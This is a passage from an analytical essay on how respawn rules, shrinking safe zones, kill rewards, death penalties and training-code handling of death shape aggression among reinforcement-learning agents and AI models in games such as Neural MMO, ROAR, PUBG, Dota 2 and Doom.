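All four lower the value a killer can expect without lowering what the player owns. Learning agents could discover tricks like these only if the game made them possible. In Neural MMO 2.0, an agent can give items to a teammate on the same tile or list them on the market, but a listed item stays in its inventory until someone buys it, so an agent under attack can't use the market to store items safely. Fanti's agents could keep a heal from a killer by using it. In the team variants, they could also give it to a nearby teammate, but they never did.

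Other differences suggest that total loss should deter people more than learning agents. Players of a persistent game may keep their belongings for years, and sometimes they have paid real money for them. A learning agent's goods normally disappear at the reset, so it loses little by dropping them near the end of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward from an item it would use 300 steps from now counts for only about 5 percent of its full value. Such an agent has little reason to build up a large stock, or to avoid a fight to keep one. It also gains little from killing for goods it can't use soon, so immediately useful loot such as food should influence its behaviour most.

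## What does a shrinking play area do to fighting?

A shrinking safe zone affects agents while they are alive, by taking away ground they can stand on, whereas the rules so far decide what an agent loses when it dies. Designers usually add one because they want more fights. According to *Player Modeling using Behavioral Signals in Competitive Online Games* (2021), a study of PUBG matches, the zone shrinks to force players to engage one another. It certainly makes them meet, but whether they then attack depends on what they gain by attacking. When Fanti varied the rewards inside a shrinking zone, the two-agent game with no competitive rewards had the most kills.

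### Crowding, damage and a deadline

PUBG players start scattered over a large map, so they can spend long stretches alone looking for weapons while others fight elsewhere, according to *Moment-to-moment Engagement Prediction through the Eyes of the Observer* (2020). Shrinking the map brings them together. If the area halves and nobody dies, each agent has on average twice as many others within reach. Kills can then double even if agents are no more inclined to attack, so a rising kill count late in a match is weaker evidence of aggression than a rising attack rate.

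The shrinking safe zone also stops agents from avoiding fights by waiting somewhere remote, though how strictly it does so depends on the damage outside it. In *ROAR*, an agent has 100 health points and loses about 35 per second in the toxic zone, so it dies within about three seconds. In the 2022 NeurIPS contest, the damage grows with distance from the safe zone. If an agent with 100 health stood still and lost one point per tick for each tile of distance (an invented rate), it would last about 49 ticks after the fog reached it, long enough to finish a fight.

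Agents can still hide inside the zone. If the zone always closes on the centre of the map, an agent can go there early and wait, and latecomers crossing open ground make easy targets. In PUBG and in Fanti's arena the zone moves to random places, so even a well-placed agent may have to give up its position. This makes territory less valuable, and holding territory was probably one reason attacks were worthwhile in Harvest.

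The zone also limits how long the game can last, but a learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards hundreds of steps away. It therefore has almost no reason to kill rivals early to have more room later.

As Fanti notes, a shrinking zone alone gives agents no reason to kill. If they earn reward only for staying alive, killing a neighbour helps only if the neighbour was dangerous or was using something scarce. Space becomes scarce only when the remaining agents no longer fit. Food usually runs short sooner, because a smaller zone contains less of it. A shrinking zone can therefore create scarcity in a game that began with plenty, and scarcity was associated with tagging in Gathering and Harvest.

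### The fog in Neural MMO

The map in the NeurIPS 2022 contest has 16,384 tiles, or 128 for each agent. If the safe zone is a square that closes on all four sides, the fog narrows it by two tiles every 16 ticks from tick 240.

| Tick | Width of the safe square | Tiles inside | Tiles per agent if all 128 are alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 128 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 400 | 108 | 11,664 | 91 |
| 560 | 88 | 7,744 | 61 |
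| 720 | 68 | 4,624 | 36 |
| 880 | 48 | 2,304 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 | 7 |
| 1,264 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because each agent starts with 128 tiles, the last column also gives the number of agents that would fit at the starting density. At tick 880, each agent would have 18 tiles if nobody had died, while 18 survivors would have 128 tiles each. The contest's list of 225 possible attack targets suggests that an agent sees a window of 15 by 15 tiles. If agents were spread evenly, that window would contain about 1.7 others at the start. At tick 880 it would contain about 12 if nobody had died, and about 1.7 if 18 agents remained. Deaths can therefore cancel the crowding completely, so kills per survivor need not rise as the zone closes.

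These density figures depend heavily on the shape of the zone. Liu and colleagues call the fog a "blue circle". A circle that touched the middle of each side at the start would leave 14 tiles per agent at tick 880, but the corners of the map would be in the fog from the start. A circle that began at the corners would leave about 63 tiles per agent. A square is a natural reading on a grid, but confirming the exact density would require checking the code.

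The length of the game is also uncertain. AIcrowd's *IJCAI 2022 The Neural MMO Challenge* gives 1,024 ticks for the preceding contest, which also had 16 teams and used maps of the same size. If the NeurIPS contest kept that length, a safe square of 900 tiles was left when the game stopped. The tie-breaking rule fits this, because it ranked teams with equal survival times by their number of survivors, which matters only if several teams can still be alive at the end. The fog alone probably didn't reduce the game to one team, although AIcrowd's *Welcome to Neural MMO Challenge 2022* tells entrants to be the last team standing.

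The shrinking area also did not make agents compete for space to stand. Only one agent can occupy a tile, so if all 128 were alive and every tile were passable, the square would become too small for them at tick 1,184. Water and stone would make this happen somewhat earlier. Agents can move every tick, while the fog moves once every 16 ticks, so it mainly catches agents that ignore it or get stuck. The fog reaches their starting positions first because they enter around the edges of the map. If they were spread evenly there, they would stand about four tiles apart, so the start is more crowded than the average of 128 tiles per agent suggests.

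The scoring gave a much clearer reason to fight. Teams earned half a point for each agent they defeated, and the top eight teams also received 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 survival points. Each of 16 equally strong teams could therefore expect 2 survival points. Eliminating one team would raise that by only 0.13 for every remaining team, but the killers alone would earn 4 points for defeating its eight members. If two equal teams fought to the finish early in the game, the winner could expect about 6.1 points in total. Each team could therefore expect about 3.1 points before the fight, compared with 2 if it stayed out. Even if the winner were too weak afterwards to earn any survival points, each team could expect 2 points from fighting, the same as for staying out.

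According to Liu and colleagues, the cautious entrants expected first place to create a decisive lead. It did for a team that could count on finishing first, but kills were worth more to an average team, which may help explain why the aggressive realikun won. This comparison ignores third teams that attack the winner of a fight. It also has little to do with the fog, since the same scoring would have encouraged the same fights on a map that never shrank.

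### Crowding without a zone

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) varied crowding in Survivor, a grid game without a safe zone. Agents eat food and can attack others in neighbouring cells, but killing carries a small penalty. With 230 agents, most ate and survived. When there were 630, agents near the food rushed in, while those farther away, near the walls, formed groups and killed others.

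More agents on the same food went with more killing, even though a kill reduced reward. But the evidence comes from pictures of the learned behaviour, without kill rates, and adding agents changed both the crowding and the food available to each. The method also trains the agents centrally, and the paper describes the groups as maximising group reward, whereas in most games in the earlier sections each agent learns for itself and a bystander's gain doesn't count. Every agent also received −0.01 at each step. If dead agents stopped receiving it, an agent that couldn't reach any food lowered the group's reward for as long as it lived.

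### Fanti's eight variants

Fanti trained agents to fight one-on-one or two-on-two in a walled room, under three levels of "competitiveness". The medium level came both with and without movable, breakable boxes, which made four variants of each kind of fight. Training lasted 10 million steps per variant, with a discount factor of 0.99, and all the agents in a variant shared the same networks.

| Level | Reward per step, alive and dead | Reward for a kill and for dying | Episode ends when | Kills per episode, two agents | Kills per episode, two teams of two |
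|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 and 0 | None | Everyone is dead | Below 1, but the most of the four variants | Near 0, but clearly more than at the medium level |
| Medium | +1 and −1 | None | One agent or team is left | Almost none late in training without boxes; near 0 with them | Near 0, falling after 4 million steps without boxes |
| High | +1 and −1 | +100 and −100 | One agent or team is left | Near 0, rising slowly | Rising slowly to about the low level |

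The low two-agent variant had no boxes and the high one did, so the best comparison is between the low and medium variants without boxes. The medium level differed from the low one in two rules. Dead agents received −1 per step, and the episode ended when one agent was left. With two agents, the episode ends at the first death, so the dead agent collects almost no penalty. Fanti notes that the two agents' returns differ by only 1. Almost all of the difference between these variants therefore comes from the ending rule.

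Under this rule a kill also ends the killer's own reward. A killer with 300 steps left to live loses about 95 units of discounted reward, almost exactly as much as its victim, so each agent does best by keeping the other alive. This makes the game nearly cooperative, although the rule was meant to make it more competitive.

Fanti's observations of the trained agents support this. In the medium variant without boxes, agents attacked almost constantly when nobody was near, but almost stopped when the opponent came within range. In variants with boxes, they attacked only when a box was in range. The agents could still attack but had learned not to attack the opponent.

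In the low variant, agents didn't seek out the opponent but nearly always attacked when it was in range. An agent that makes a kill there keeps earning reward until the zone kills it. The kill also removes a competitor for heals and a neighbour whose melee attack does far more damage than the zone. Since attacking takes only time, a small advantage is enough to make it worthwhile.

Fanti expects that more training on the last phases of an episode, when agents have to fight for a place in the shrinking zone, could bring back fighting in the peaceful variants. This seems unlikely with two agents and the medium ending rule, because the episode ends when one agent dies, so the survivor gains almost nothing from winning the last safe spot. Fights for space would make more sense in the low variant, where the survivor keeps earning reward, or with three or more agents, where the first kill doesn't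 end the episode.

### Did survival outweigh the kill reward?

The high variant should have encouraged killing, since a kill brought a reward of 100. Fanti explains the low number of kills by arguing that it is better not to fight early, because living longer may bring a much higher reward than the kill. This would be right if rewards were simply added up. An agent that lived for 500 steps and then killed its opponent would collect 600, compared with 100 for one that killed at once.

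The agents trained on discounted reward, however. At a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless life at 1 per step is worth only 100, the same as a single kill. If an agent is certain to kill its opponent after N steps, its return is

(1 + γ + … + γ^(N − 1)) + 100·γ^N = 100·(1 − γ^N) + 100·γ^N = 100.

The answer doesn't depend on N. Ignoring the +1 for the step of the kill itself, killing now and killing later are worth the same, so the survival reward can't explain why agents waited. Waiting is slightly worse, because the opponent might attack first.

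The penalty for dying is a better explanation. Suppose a fight ends quickly and the attacker wins with probability P. The attacker's expected return is 100·P − 100·(1 − P). If neither agent attacks, the zone kills one of them after N steps, with equal probability for each, and their average return is 100 − 150·γ^N.

| Steps until the zone kills one agent | Average return without a fight | Chance of winning that makes attacking worthwhile |
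|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93 | 96% |
| 100 | 45 | 73% |
| 40 | About 0 | 50% |

Evenly matched agents should therefore leave each other alone until about the last 40 steps. But an agent that could kill a passive opponent almost every time should attack immediately, so the peace wouldn't last if either agent learned to do this.

Fanti's agents did not behave consistently. In some episodes one killed the other early, in others they didn't meet until the zone forced them out, and in others they died because they didn't follow the zone reliably. They also left heals in plain sight, which agents in the other two-agent variants collected. They may never have learned the game well enough to respond to its incentives. Large, rare rewards of 100 and −100 can make it harder to learn the value of small ones, such as those for staying in the zone. Fanti also acknowledges that 10 million steps is significantly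 less training than comparable work uses.

Fanti suggests raising the kill reward, among other remedies. By the same arithmetic, any reward above 100 would make an immediate kill better than a later one at this discount factor. Raising it would do little for agents that have not learned to follow the zone.

### When agents prefer the damage

In most of the team variants, the reward rose until about 4 million steps and then fell. At 4 million steps, agents followed the zone fairly well and tended to gather towards its middle. By 10 million, they had spread into different corners of the map, often outside the safe area, and one member of a team frequently died early.

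Fanti thinks agents had learned that standing near others is dangerous. An attack does much more damage than being outside the safe area, so avoiding other agents is more urgent than staying inside. Suppose a rival inside the area kills an agent with a probability of 2 percent per step, while being outside takes one of the agent's 100 health points per step. The agent would last about 50 steps on average inside and 100 outside. When the damage outside is this mild, the agents scatter instead of gathering, and kills can fall as the area shrinks.

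The shared reward probably added to this, as Fanti also notes. A team keeps earning reward as long as one member is alive, so it loses little reward if a teammate is eliminated early. By contrast, the agents in the two-agent medium variants stopped attacking and didn't run away from each other.

All eight variants had a shrinking zone, so comparing them shows how rewards and ending rules change behaviour inside one, but not the effect of the zone itself. Measuring that would require training the same agents in the same arena without the zone.

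### Multimodal models in a toxic zone

The players in *ROAR* are general-purpose AI models rather than agents trained for the game. The free-for-all takes place in a square arena 100 metres wide. In a sample of the game's data, the toxic zone starts 70 metres from the centre, roughly at the corners, and closes in at 0.245 metres per second. It reaches the centre after about 286 seconds, just before the five-minute limit. If the safe area is a circle, the zone removes only the corners for about the first 80 seconds. With all four agents alive, the space per agent falls from 2,500 square metres at the start to about 870 after 150 seconds and about 100 after 240.

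The score avoids the problem in Fanti's medium variant:

score = 0.75 × (kills ÷ 3) + 0.25 × (survival time ÷ length of the match).

Each kill is worth 0.25, as much as surviving the whole match. The formula divides survival time by the actual length of the match, so an agent that kills its last opponent early gains 0.25 and still gets the full survival score. An opponent that dies in the zone presumably gives nobody any points, so an agent that can aim well should attack before the zone kills its opponents.

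*ROAR* describes the zone as progressively intensifying the fighting, but the experiments don't test this, since every free-for-all and team match includes the zone. A comparison with matches without the zone would also be hard to interpret, because the prompt tells the model to eliminate opponents and describes every visible character as an opponent to "engage" without hesitation. It also says that the game is virtual and that shooting harms nobody. This kind of wording can matter, as Masumori and Ikegami's trials suggest. GPT-4o made far fewer attacks in their trials when the prompt included one sentence about a game, whereas *ROAR*'s prompt is meant to encourage attacks.

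In these results, fighting depended heavily on skill. In the turn-based version, where the game waits for the models to answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.82 in the free-for-all and GPT-5.4 scored 0.54. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds regardless, they scored 0.54 and 0.33. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.18 in the turn-based version and 0.21 in the real-time one. Its shooting accuracy was 0.00 in both, so nearly all its points must have come from staying alive. A score of 0.21 out of a possible 0.25 for survival means it lasted about 84 percent of the average match. The shrinking zone limited how long it could avoid a fight but didn't make it fight effectively.

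A delay experiment with one model supports the same point. Qwen 3.5 27B played against rule-based bots in a game that advanced every 250 milliseconds, and the researchers added waiting time to each of the model's answers.

| Added delay | Kills | Survival time | Shots that hit a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 242 seconds | 27% |
| 250 milliseconds | 0.48 | 226 seconds | 25% |
| 1 second | 0.08 | 195 seconds | 14% |
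| 3 seconds | 0.00 | 136 seconds | 7% |

The kill and survival figures come from the free-for-all and team games, and the accuracy figures from all the game's levels. The model went from more than one kill every two matches to none, although the zone, prompt and scoring stayed the same. Comparing kill counts between two zones would therefore require agents that aim equally well in both.

The shrinking zone probably caused many of the deaths in *ROAR*. In a tournament between four open models, a rule-based bot and a random policy, the six averaged about 0.29 kills per match at the 250-millisecond setting. But a four-agent free-for-all that ends with one survivor has three deaths, or 0.75 per agent, and a team match has at least 0.5 per agent. These levels have no turrets, so the zone must have caused most of the deaths that weren't kills, which on these numbers is roughly half of all deaths.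 Counting deaths instead of kills would therefore greatly overestimate how much the agents fought.

### What human players do

Data from PUBG cover far more matches, but all of them have a shrinking zone too. In *Survival of the Fittest in PlayerUnknown's BattleGrounds*, Rokad, Acharya and colleagues (2019) analysed 4.5 million records, each summarising one player's match. Most players had no kills, and most of those players dealt no damage.

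That doesn't mean most players were peaceful. If nobody returns, a match of 100 players can have at most 99 kills, which is less than one per player. If a few players get several each, most can end up with none.

Rokad and colleagues report that 0.37 percent of all players won without a kill and 0.11 percent won without dealing damage. They conclude that more kills mean a better chance of winning. If matches and teams are full, 1 percent of players win in solo games, 2 percent in pairs and 4 percent in squads of four. With the mix of match types they report, about 2 percent of all players would be winners, so nearly a fifth of winners would have had no kills. That is a large share for a game whose rules push everyone into the same small area, though some of these winners will have had teammates who did the killing.

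The link between kills and placing is also hard to interpret, because players who survive longer have more time to kill, and good players both survive and kill. Walking distance had the strongest correlation with placing, at 0.81, but players who live longer walk farther, partly because the zone keeps making them move. Kills could likewise be a result of surviving longer rather than a cause of it.

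Rokad and colleagues also interpret their data as showing that squads play more aggressively than solo players or pairs, which they attribute to squad members being able to revive each other. But players in pairs can also revive each other, and the paper describes them as being as cautious as solo players, so revival alone does not seem to explain the difference. Squads may also fight more because they outnumber many of the opponents they meet, or because a squad that loses one member still has three left, while a pair has only one.

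Each record gives only match totals, so these data can't show whether players attack more readily as the zone closes. PUBG's publisher also offers detailed telemetry, from which *Moment-to-moment Engagement Prediction through the Eyes of the Observer* extracted 40 features of play. If the telemetry includes players' locations and the times of their shots, researchers could measure this directly by calculating, for each phase, how often someone shoots when players with similar equipment meet.

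## What do kill rewards and death penalties add?

Respawn delays, looting and safe zones change the value of a kill through their effects later in the game, while a kill reward or death penalty changes it immediately. Wins are too rare for an agent to learn much from them, so designers usually add these rewards and penalties to help agents learn to win rather than to study fighting.

### Why winning is a poor teacher

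In the Quake III capture-the-flag game, Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded some agents only at the end of each match, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These agents learned nothing, probably in large part because of discounting. A match lasts 4,500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward has less than a billionth of a billionth of its full weight at the start of the match. Even 30 seconds before the end, it has only about 1 percent.

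Kills are also rare for an agent that starts by acting at random. Chaplot and Lample (2017) write in *Arnold*, a paper about their Doom bot of the same name, that a kill can require an agent to pick up a weapon, aim and fire several times, and that random play almost never produces that sequence. So designers often reward smaller steps too. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a Doom agent that got a reward of 0.1 for each hit or pickup, because a kill with the starting pistol takes several shots.

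Agents can sometimes learn to fight without kill rewards or death penalties. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for winning or losing. They raised the discount factor to 0.99996 per step, so that rewards kept much of their weight for about an hour of play instead of three minutes. The agent learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, against about 100 for a scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It was weak early in a game but learned to coordinate fights towards the end, although it was never rewarded for kills.

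### What a payment does to one attack

Let K be the kill reward and L the death penalty. An attacker that kills with probability p and dies with probability q gains, on average,

extra value of an attack = pK − qL.

In the earlier three-agent example, with p = 0.6, q = 0.3 and an effort of 2, food gains and losses cancel out at any respawn delay, so whether an agent should attack depends on the kill reward and death penalty.

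| Kill reward K | Death penalty L | Value of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | +4 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | +1 |
| 10 | 20 | −2 |

In the last row, the kill reward and death penalty cancel out, because this attacker wins twice as often as it dies and the penalty is twice the reward. Together they encourage attacking only if p/q is greater than L/K. With K = L = 10, an agent that wins 10 percent of its fights and dies in 80 percent would lose 7 per attack on average. The same reward and penalty can therefore push strong agents to attack and weak ones to keep away.

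A kill reward can make attacking worthwhile even in large groups, as can loot that goes straight to the killer. In the eight-agent example with a respawn delay of 100 steps, a kill reward of about 7.8 is enough, or what each agent earns from food in about 62 steps.

If victims respawn, the killer can earn the kill reward again. The next table assumes an agent that always wins, needs 20 steps to find and kill its rival, and gets a reward of 10 per kill.

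| Respawn delay | Kills in 1,000 steps | Total kill reward | Discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 33 | 330 | 31.4 |
| 100 steps | 9 | 90 | 11.7 |
| Permanent death | 1 | 10 | 8.2 |

As in a deathmatch, a longer absence makes killing less profitable, because the killer has to wait for its next payment.

The killer keeps its reward even after the victim respawns and the game returns to its earlier state. A designer could instead take back the reward when the change is undone. *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats health this way. Its reward is the change in the agent's health divided by 100, plus 1 for a kill, so an agent that loses 40 health and later regains it gets a net health reward of zero. This was meant to avoid favouring the preservation of health over killing. Applied to kills, the same principle would take back the killer's reward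 K when its victim respawned. The agent would still get a prompt signal for a successful attack, but would gain little by repeating it.

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. In its exact form, which also corrects for discounting, it doesn't change which policy is best. Berner and colleagues based their rewards on it only loosely, and they note that its guarantees don't apply to those rewards.

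### The numbers in three systems

| System | Reward for a kill | Charge for a death | What the ablations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | −0.6, on top of rewards for the gold and experience gained | −1 | All the partial rewards together |
| Quake III, the game's own points | 1, or 2 if the victim carried the flag | 0 | All the points together |
| Quake III, evolved rewards | Starts between 0.1 and 10, then evolves | Starts between −0.1 and −10, then evolves | The evolved weights, replaced by the game's points |
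| Arnold | Positive, size not given | Negative for suicide and lost health, size not given | Parts of the network, no reward terms |

None of the ablations in the table (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed) isolates the effect of the kill reward or the death penalty.

OpenAI Five gets a reward of −0.6 for each kill. Berner and colleagues explain that a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, for which the agent gets 0.006 and 0.002 per unit, so the deduction reduces a total that would otherwise be too large. If a kill brought 200 of each (an invented figure), the killer would get 1.6 for them and 1.0 after the deduction.

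Three further rules change what a death costs:

- Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the five enemies. When a hero dies and gets −1, every opponent gains 0.2, including those that had no part in the fight.
- Every reward except the one for winning shrinks as the game goes on, by 40 percent every ten minutes. A death costs a fifth as much as a win brings at the start, and about a twenty-third as much after 30 minutes. Heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward and dominate the learning.
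- Teammates share their rewards to a degree called team spirit, which rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 1, all five split every reward equally, so the hero that dies loses 0.2, the same as each of its teammates. Sacrificing itself for the team then costs it no more than it costs them.

The team chose the reward weights by hand at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterward. Kills would have helped the agent even without a reward for them. During the first match against the champions, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning dropped after it lost three heroes in quick succession, and reached 95 percent after it killed three of the champions' heroes.

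In Quake III, Jaderberg and colleagues let the reward weights evolve. They trained 30 agents at once and regularly compared pairs of them. An agent that did badly copied the other's network and reward weights, and some of the copied weights were then raised or lowered by 20 percent. Selection depended only on winning matches, but between selections each agent learned from rewards set by its own weights.

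The weight for picking up the enemy's flag started large and later shrank, while the weight for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag roughly doubled relative to the rest. The plot of these weights covers three of the thirteen events, which don't include being tagged.

This suggests that rewarding tags more heavily helped teams win, but the evidence is weak. When losers copy everything from winners, a reward weight can spread because it came with a good network. In another test, Jaderberg and colleagues artificially cut the finished agents' tagging accuracy from 80 to 40 percent, and the agents' chance of beating a mid-level scripted bot team fell from about 100 to 90 percent. They might have recovered some of that loss if they had retrained.

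Agents trained with the evolved weights did better than those trained with fixed points when the rest of the training was the same. In a version of the game without opponents, agents with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match and those with fixed points captured 14. Nobody could be tagged in that version, so at least part of the improvement was in navigation and cooperation.

*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) describes a bot called Arnold. Its fighting network gets positive rewards for kills and pickups and negative rewards for suicide, lost health and spent ammunition. Being killed has no separate penalty, but a killed bot is still penalized for the health it lost. A second network, which moves the bot around when no enemy is in sight, gets a small reward for distance travelled.

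Chaplot and Lample say they trained Arnold to maximise its ratio of kills to deaths. This goal is more cautious than maximising frags, the contest's measure, because being killed by an opponent doesn't reduce a bot's frags and only loses it time. A bot with Arnold's 2016 Track 1 record of 532 kills and 217 deaths improves its ratio only if it wins further fights more than 2.45 times as often as it loses them. Arnold had the best ratio on both tracks and came second in frags on both. These results are consistent with a more cautious goal, but Arnold also crouched constantly, which made it harder to hit and slower to chase opponents, so the reward may not explain them.

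### Three opponents from one game

The three built-in opponents in the 2022 NeurIPS Neural MMO contest come closer to showing how reward terms affect behaviour, because they all played under the same rules for death, fog and food. Liu and colleagues trained the "reckless" bots with general rewards, and these bots were good at fighting and trading but cooperated poorly. Training the reckless bots further with an additional reward produced the "ruthless" bots, which were hostile but worked as a team. Training them further with penalties instead produced the "coward" bots.

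The cowards never struck a more capable rival first, and they also avoided strong non-player characters. They moved quickly to the edges of the map and sniped at opponents who came towards them. So the penalties changed whom they attacked and from where, as the ratio rule predicts. If the penalty for a death is five times the reward for a kill, an attacker that kills with probability p = 0.6 and dies with probability q = 0.3 should leave its target alone. One that shoots from a distance with p = 0.4 and q = 0.05 should still shoot, because it kills eight times as often as it dies. A death penalty meant to reduce killing may therefore lead to ambushes instead.

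Liu and colleagues describe these rewards and penalties only in words, even in the appendix. They don't give the sizes, or attack rates for the three kinds of bot, so we can't tell how large a penalty it takes to make a fighter cautious. The organisers released baseline code, which may contain the exact reward and penalty terms.

### How the payments go wrong

**Repeated kills of the same victims.** A kill reward lets agents score repeatedly on a weak opponent that keeps returning. If this were happening, a few victims would account for most kills and die soon after each return. The contest tables in *ViZDoom Competitions* give each bot's total kills and deaths but not who killed whom. On Track 1 in 2016, three of the nine bots, 5vision, ColbyMules and AbyssII, were the victims in 46 percent of all kills. The worst bot, Ivomi, was the victim in only 4 percent, because most of its deaths were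 suicides. In 2017 the organisers imposed a ten-second wait before respawning, partly to limit such easy kills.

Rewarding agents for attacks rather than kills can weaken the incentive to win, even without respawning. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a small real-time strategy game for research, an agent gets 10 for winning and 1 for each valid attack it issues, so ten attacks give as much reward as a win. The paper acknowledges that agents can get more from these additional rewards than from winning. Its designers kept the win reward modest because very large rewards seemed, anecdotally, to make learning worse.

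Some designers give agents a small negative reward for every step they live, to make them hurry. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless life at −0.01 per step is worth −1. If an agent expects no other reward, dying at once is better whenever the death penalty is smaller than 1. When agents learn this, deaths that no opponent caused become more common while the average return rises. A high suicide count alone isn't enough to diagnose the problem. Ivomi's suicides, for example, probably came from firing rockets in narrow spaces, where the blast easily hits the shooter.

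If the penalty for dying is too large, agents stop fighting even when they could win. In Fanti's high-competitiveness variant, which gave 100 for a kill and −100 for dying, evenly matched agents had reason to leave each other alone until close to the end. Penalties for attacking can also make agents passive. Lample and Chaplot report that an early version of their bot fired constantly, in case an enemy crossed its line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition changed nothing, and a large one made the bot stop firing altogether.

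They concluded that the bot couldn't reliably detect enemies, which would explain why no penalty in between worked. Suppose every frame looks alike to the agent, and each shot has a 1 percent chance of a kill that brings a reward of 1. The agent then does best to fire all the time if the penalty per shot is below 0.01, and never to fire if it is above. Once the agent can tell when an enemy is in view, the same penalty can stop the wasted shots and leave the good ones. So an agent that never attacks may be avoiding a penalty, or it may be unable to tell when to attack.

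A "camper" stays in one place and waits for enemies to come past. Lample and Chaplot's bot, Arnold, did this when a single network controlled both movement and fighting, and they split the network partly to prevent it. They also began reporting kills alongside the kill-to-death ratio, since an agent can get a good ratio by camping. On the small known map, the version without the movement network collected 14 items in 15 minutes, against 46 for the full bot, but it made more kills (167 against 138) and died more often. An agent can therefore stay put and still make many kills, so kill counts alone won't reveal camping.

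Speed and accuracy help to identify camping. On one map in the 2017 contest, the bot TBoy averaged 2.5 km/h, about a sixth of its usual speed. It attacked 1,618 times for 13 kills, and only 8 percent of its attacks did any damage. It might have been camping or stuck, but by number of attacks it would be one of the most aggressive bots on that map. Arnold's successors were programmed to run forward whenever they had stood still for about a second.

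### Should an experiment on aggression pay for kills?

A kill reward gives agents a motive to attack, which undermines an experiment meant to test whether they attack each other without being told to. If the agents in Gathering had received a point for each tag, the same as for an apple, their tagging would have shown little about scarcity. Some training tricks go further and force the action instead of rewarding it. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* describes one that makes the agent shoot whenever an enemy is under its crosshair during training, which could leave it with a habit unrelated to the incentives.

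Rewarding only some agents for kills can also influence the others, like the invading bots in Melting Pot's Territory games, which trained alongside agents rewarded for zapping.

However, if agents never learned to aim, the absence of attacks doesn't show that they chose peace. A kill in a shooter takes a long chain of correct actions, and an agent that gains only indirectly from killing may not complete the chain often enough to discover the gain. We would then expect zero attacks under any respawn rule. This objection matters most in games like Doom. In Gathering, agents tag each other by accident early in training, so they don't need a kill reward to discover tagging.

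Designers can also improve an agent's fighting without increasing the reward for kills. Lample and Chaplot trained their network to report whether an enemy was on the screen, as a side task. After 65 hours, the best kill-to-death ratio was above 4, compared with less than 2 without the side task, although the rewards were the same. This kind of training suits an experiment on motives better than a kill reward does, because it improves fighting skill without adding an incentive to fight.

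Another option is to reward kills early in training, then remove the reward and keep training until behaviour settles. If attacks stop, the reward was sustaining them. If they continue, the rules of play may be enough to produce them, but the agents may also be continuing a fight they would never have started without the reward. When everyone else shoots on sight, an agent does better by shooting first, even if all of them would score higher in peace. Persistent attacks are therefore harder to interpret, and call for a comparison with agents that were never rewarded for kills.

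## How does the training code's treatment of death change what agents learn?

Agents may learn to treat death as a penalty even when the designer sets the death penalty to zero. The training code has to determine how much future reward to count after an agent dies, and programs differ on this. Under the same game rules, an agent can therefore lose almost all of its expected future reward by dying, or almost none.

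### How a learner estimates its future

Many learning methods rely on a value estimate, a network's guess at the return an agent can expect from its present situation. After each step, training moves the guess towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × estimated value of the next situation

Researchers call the use of the second term bootstrapping because the network learns partly from its own estimates. When an episode really ends, there is no next situation, so the target is just the reward. The code must therefore record at every step whether another situation follows.

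Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and a dead agent returns after 10 steps. An agent that stays alive has a value of 100. The table shows how much one death reduces this value under three ways of handling death in the code.

| What the code does at a death | What the agent's estimate includes afterwards | Cost of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the agent's episode | Nothing | 100 |
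| Lets the agent's record run on through the wait | 10 steps without reward, then normal play | 9.6 |
| Treats the death as a mere cut-off | The estimated value of the next situation, about 100 | About 0 |

Only the middle row matches the rules. If the code ends the episode at death, the agent learns to treat a ten-step absence as permanent, which gives it ten times as much reason to avoid a fight. The gap is smaller in a dangerous world, where the agent is likely to die soon anyway. If it has a 1 percent chance of dying at every step, a death lowers its expected return by about 50 when the code ends the episode and by about 9 when the record continues through the absence.

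The effect of the cut-off is harder to predict than the table suggests. If the next situation is the agent's first view after respawning, its value is close to 100. If it is the moment of death, the network never learns what follows, so its estimate depends on its experience of similar views and may be any number. Some code also removes the wait from the agent's experience by storing only the steps in which the agent acted, so that the first step after respawning directly follows the step of the death.

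A fourth method, which researchers call masking, keeps the record running but replaces a dead agent's observation with zeros. In a game with respawning, dying should then lower the agent's estimated return by the same amount as in the middle row, unless the zeros look the same throughout the wait. In that case the network can't tell how much of the wait is left and learns a single average value for being dead. With one-step updates like the one above, a ten-step absence lowers the estimate by about 9.2 instead of 9.6, which hardly matters, but a 100-step absence lowers it by about 50 instead of 63. Adding a countdown to the input would correct this.

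### The same attack under three codings

In the two-agent example from earlier (p = 0.6, q = 0.3, c = 2), the training code's treatment of death changes L, the length of the victim's loss, but not G, the length of the killer's gain, because the killer stays alive and its rival is gone for as long as the game's rules set.

| Respawn delay | Record runs on | Episode ends at death | Death is a cut-off |
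|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −0.6 | −14.1 | +0.9 |
| 25 steps | +1.3 | −10.3 | +4.7 |
| 100 steps | +7.5 | +2.0 | +17.0 |
| Permanent death | +13 | +13 | +28 |

With a respawn delay of 25 steps, the rules make attacking worthwhile, but an agent whose episode ends at death should learn to keep away. With a delay of 10 steps, an agent that learns from cut-offs should attack even though the rules don't make attacking worthwhile.

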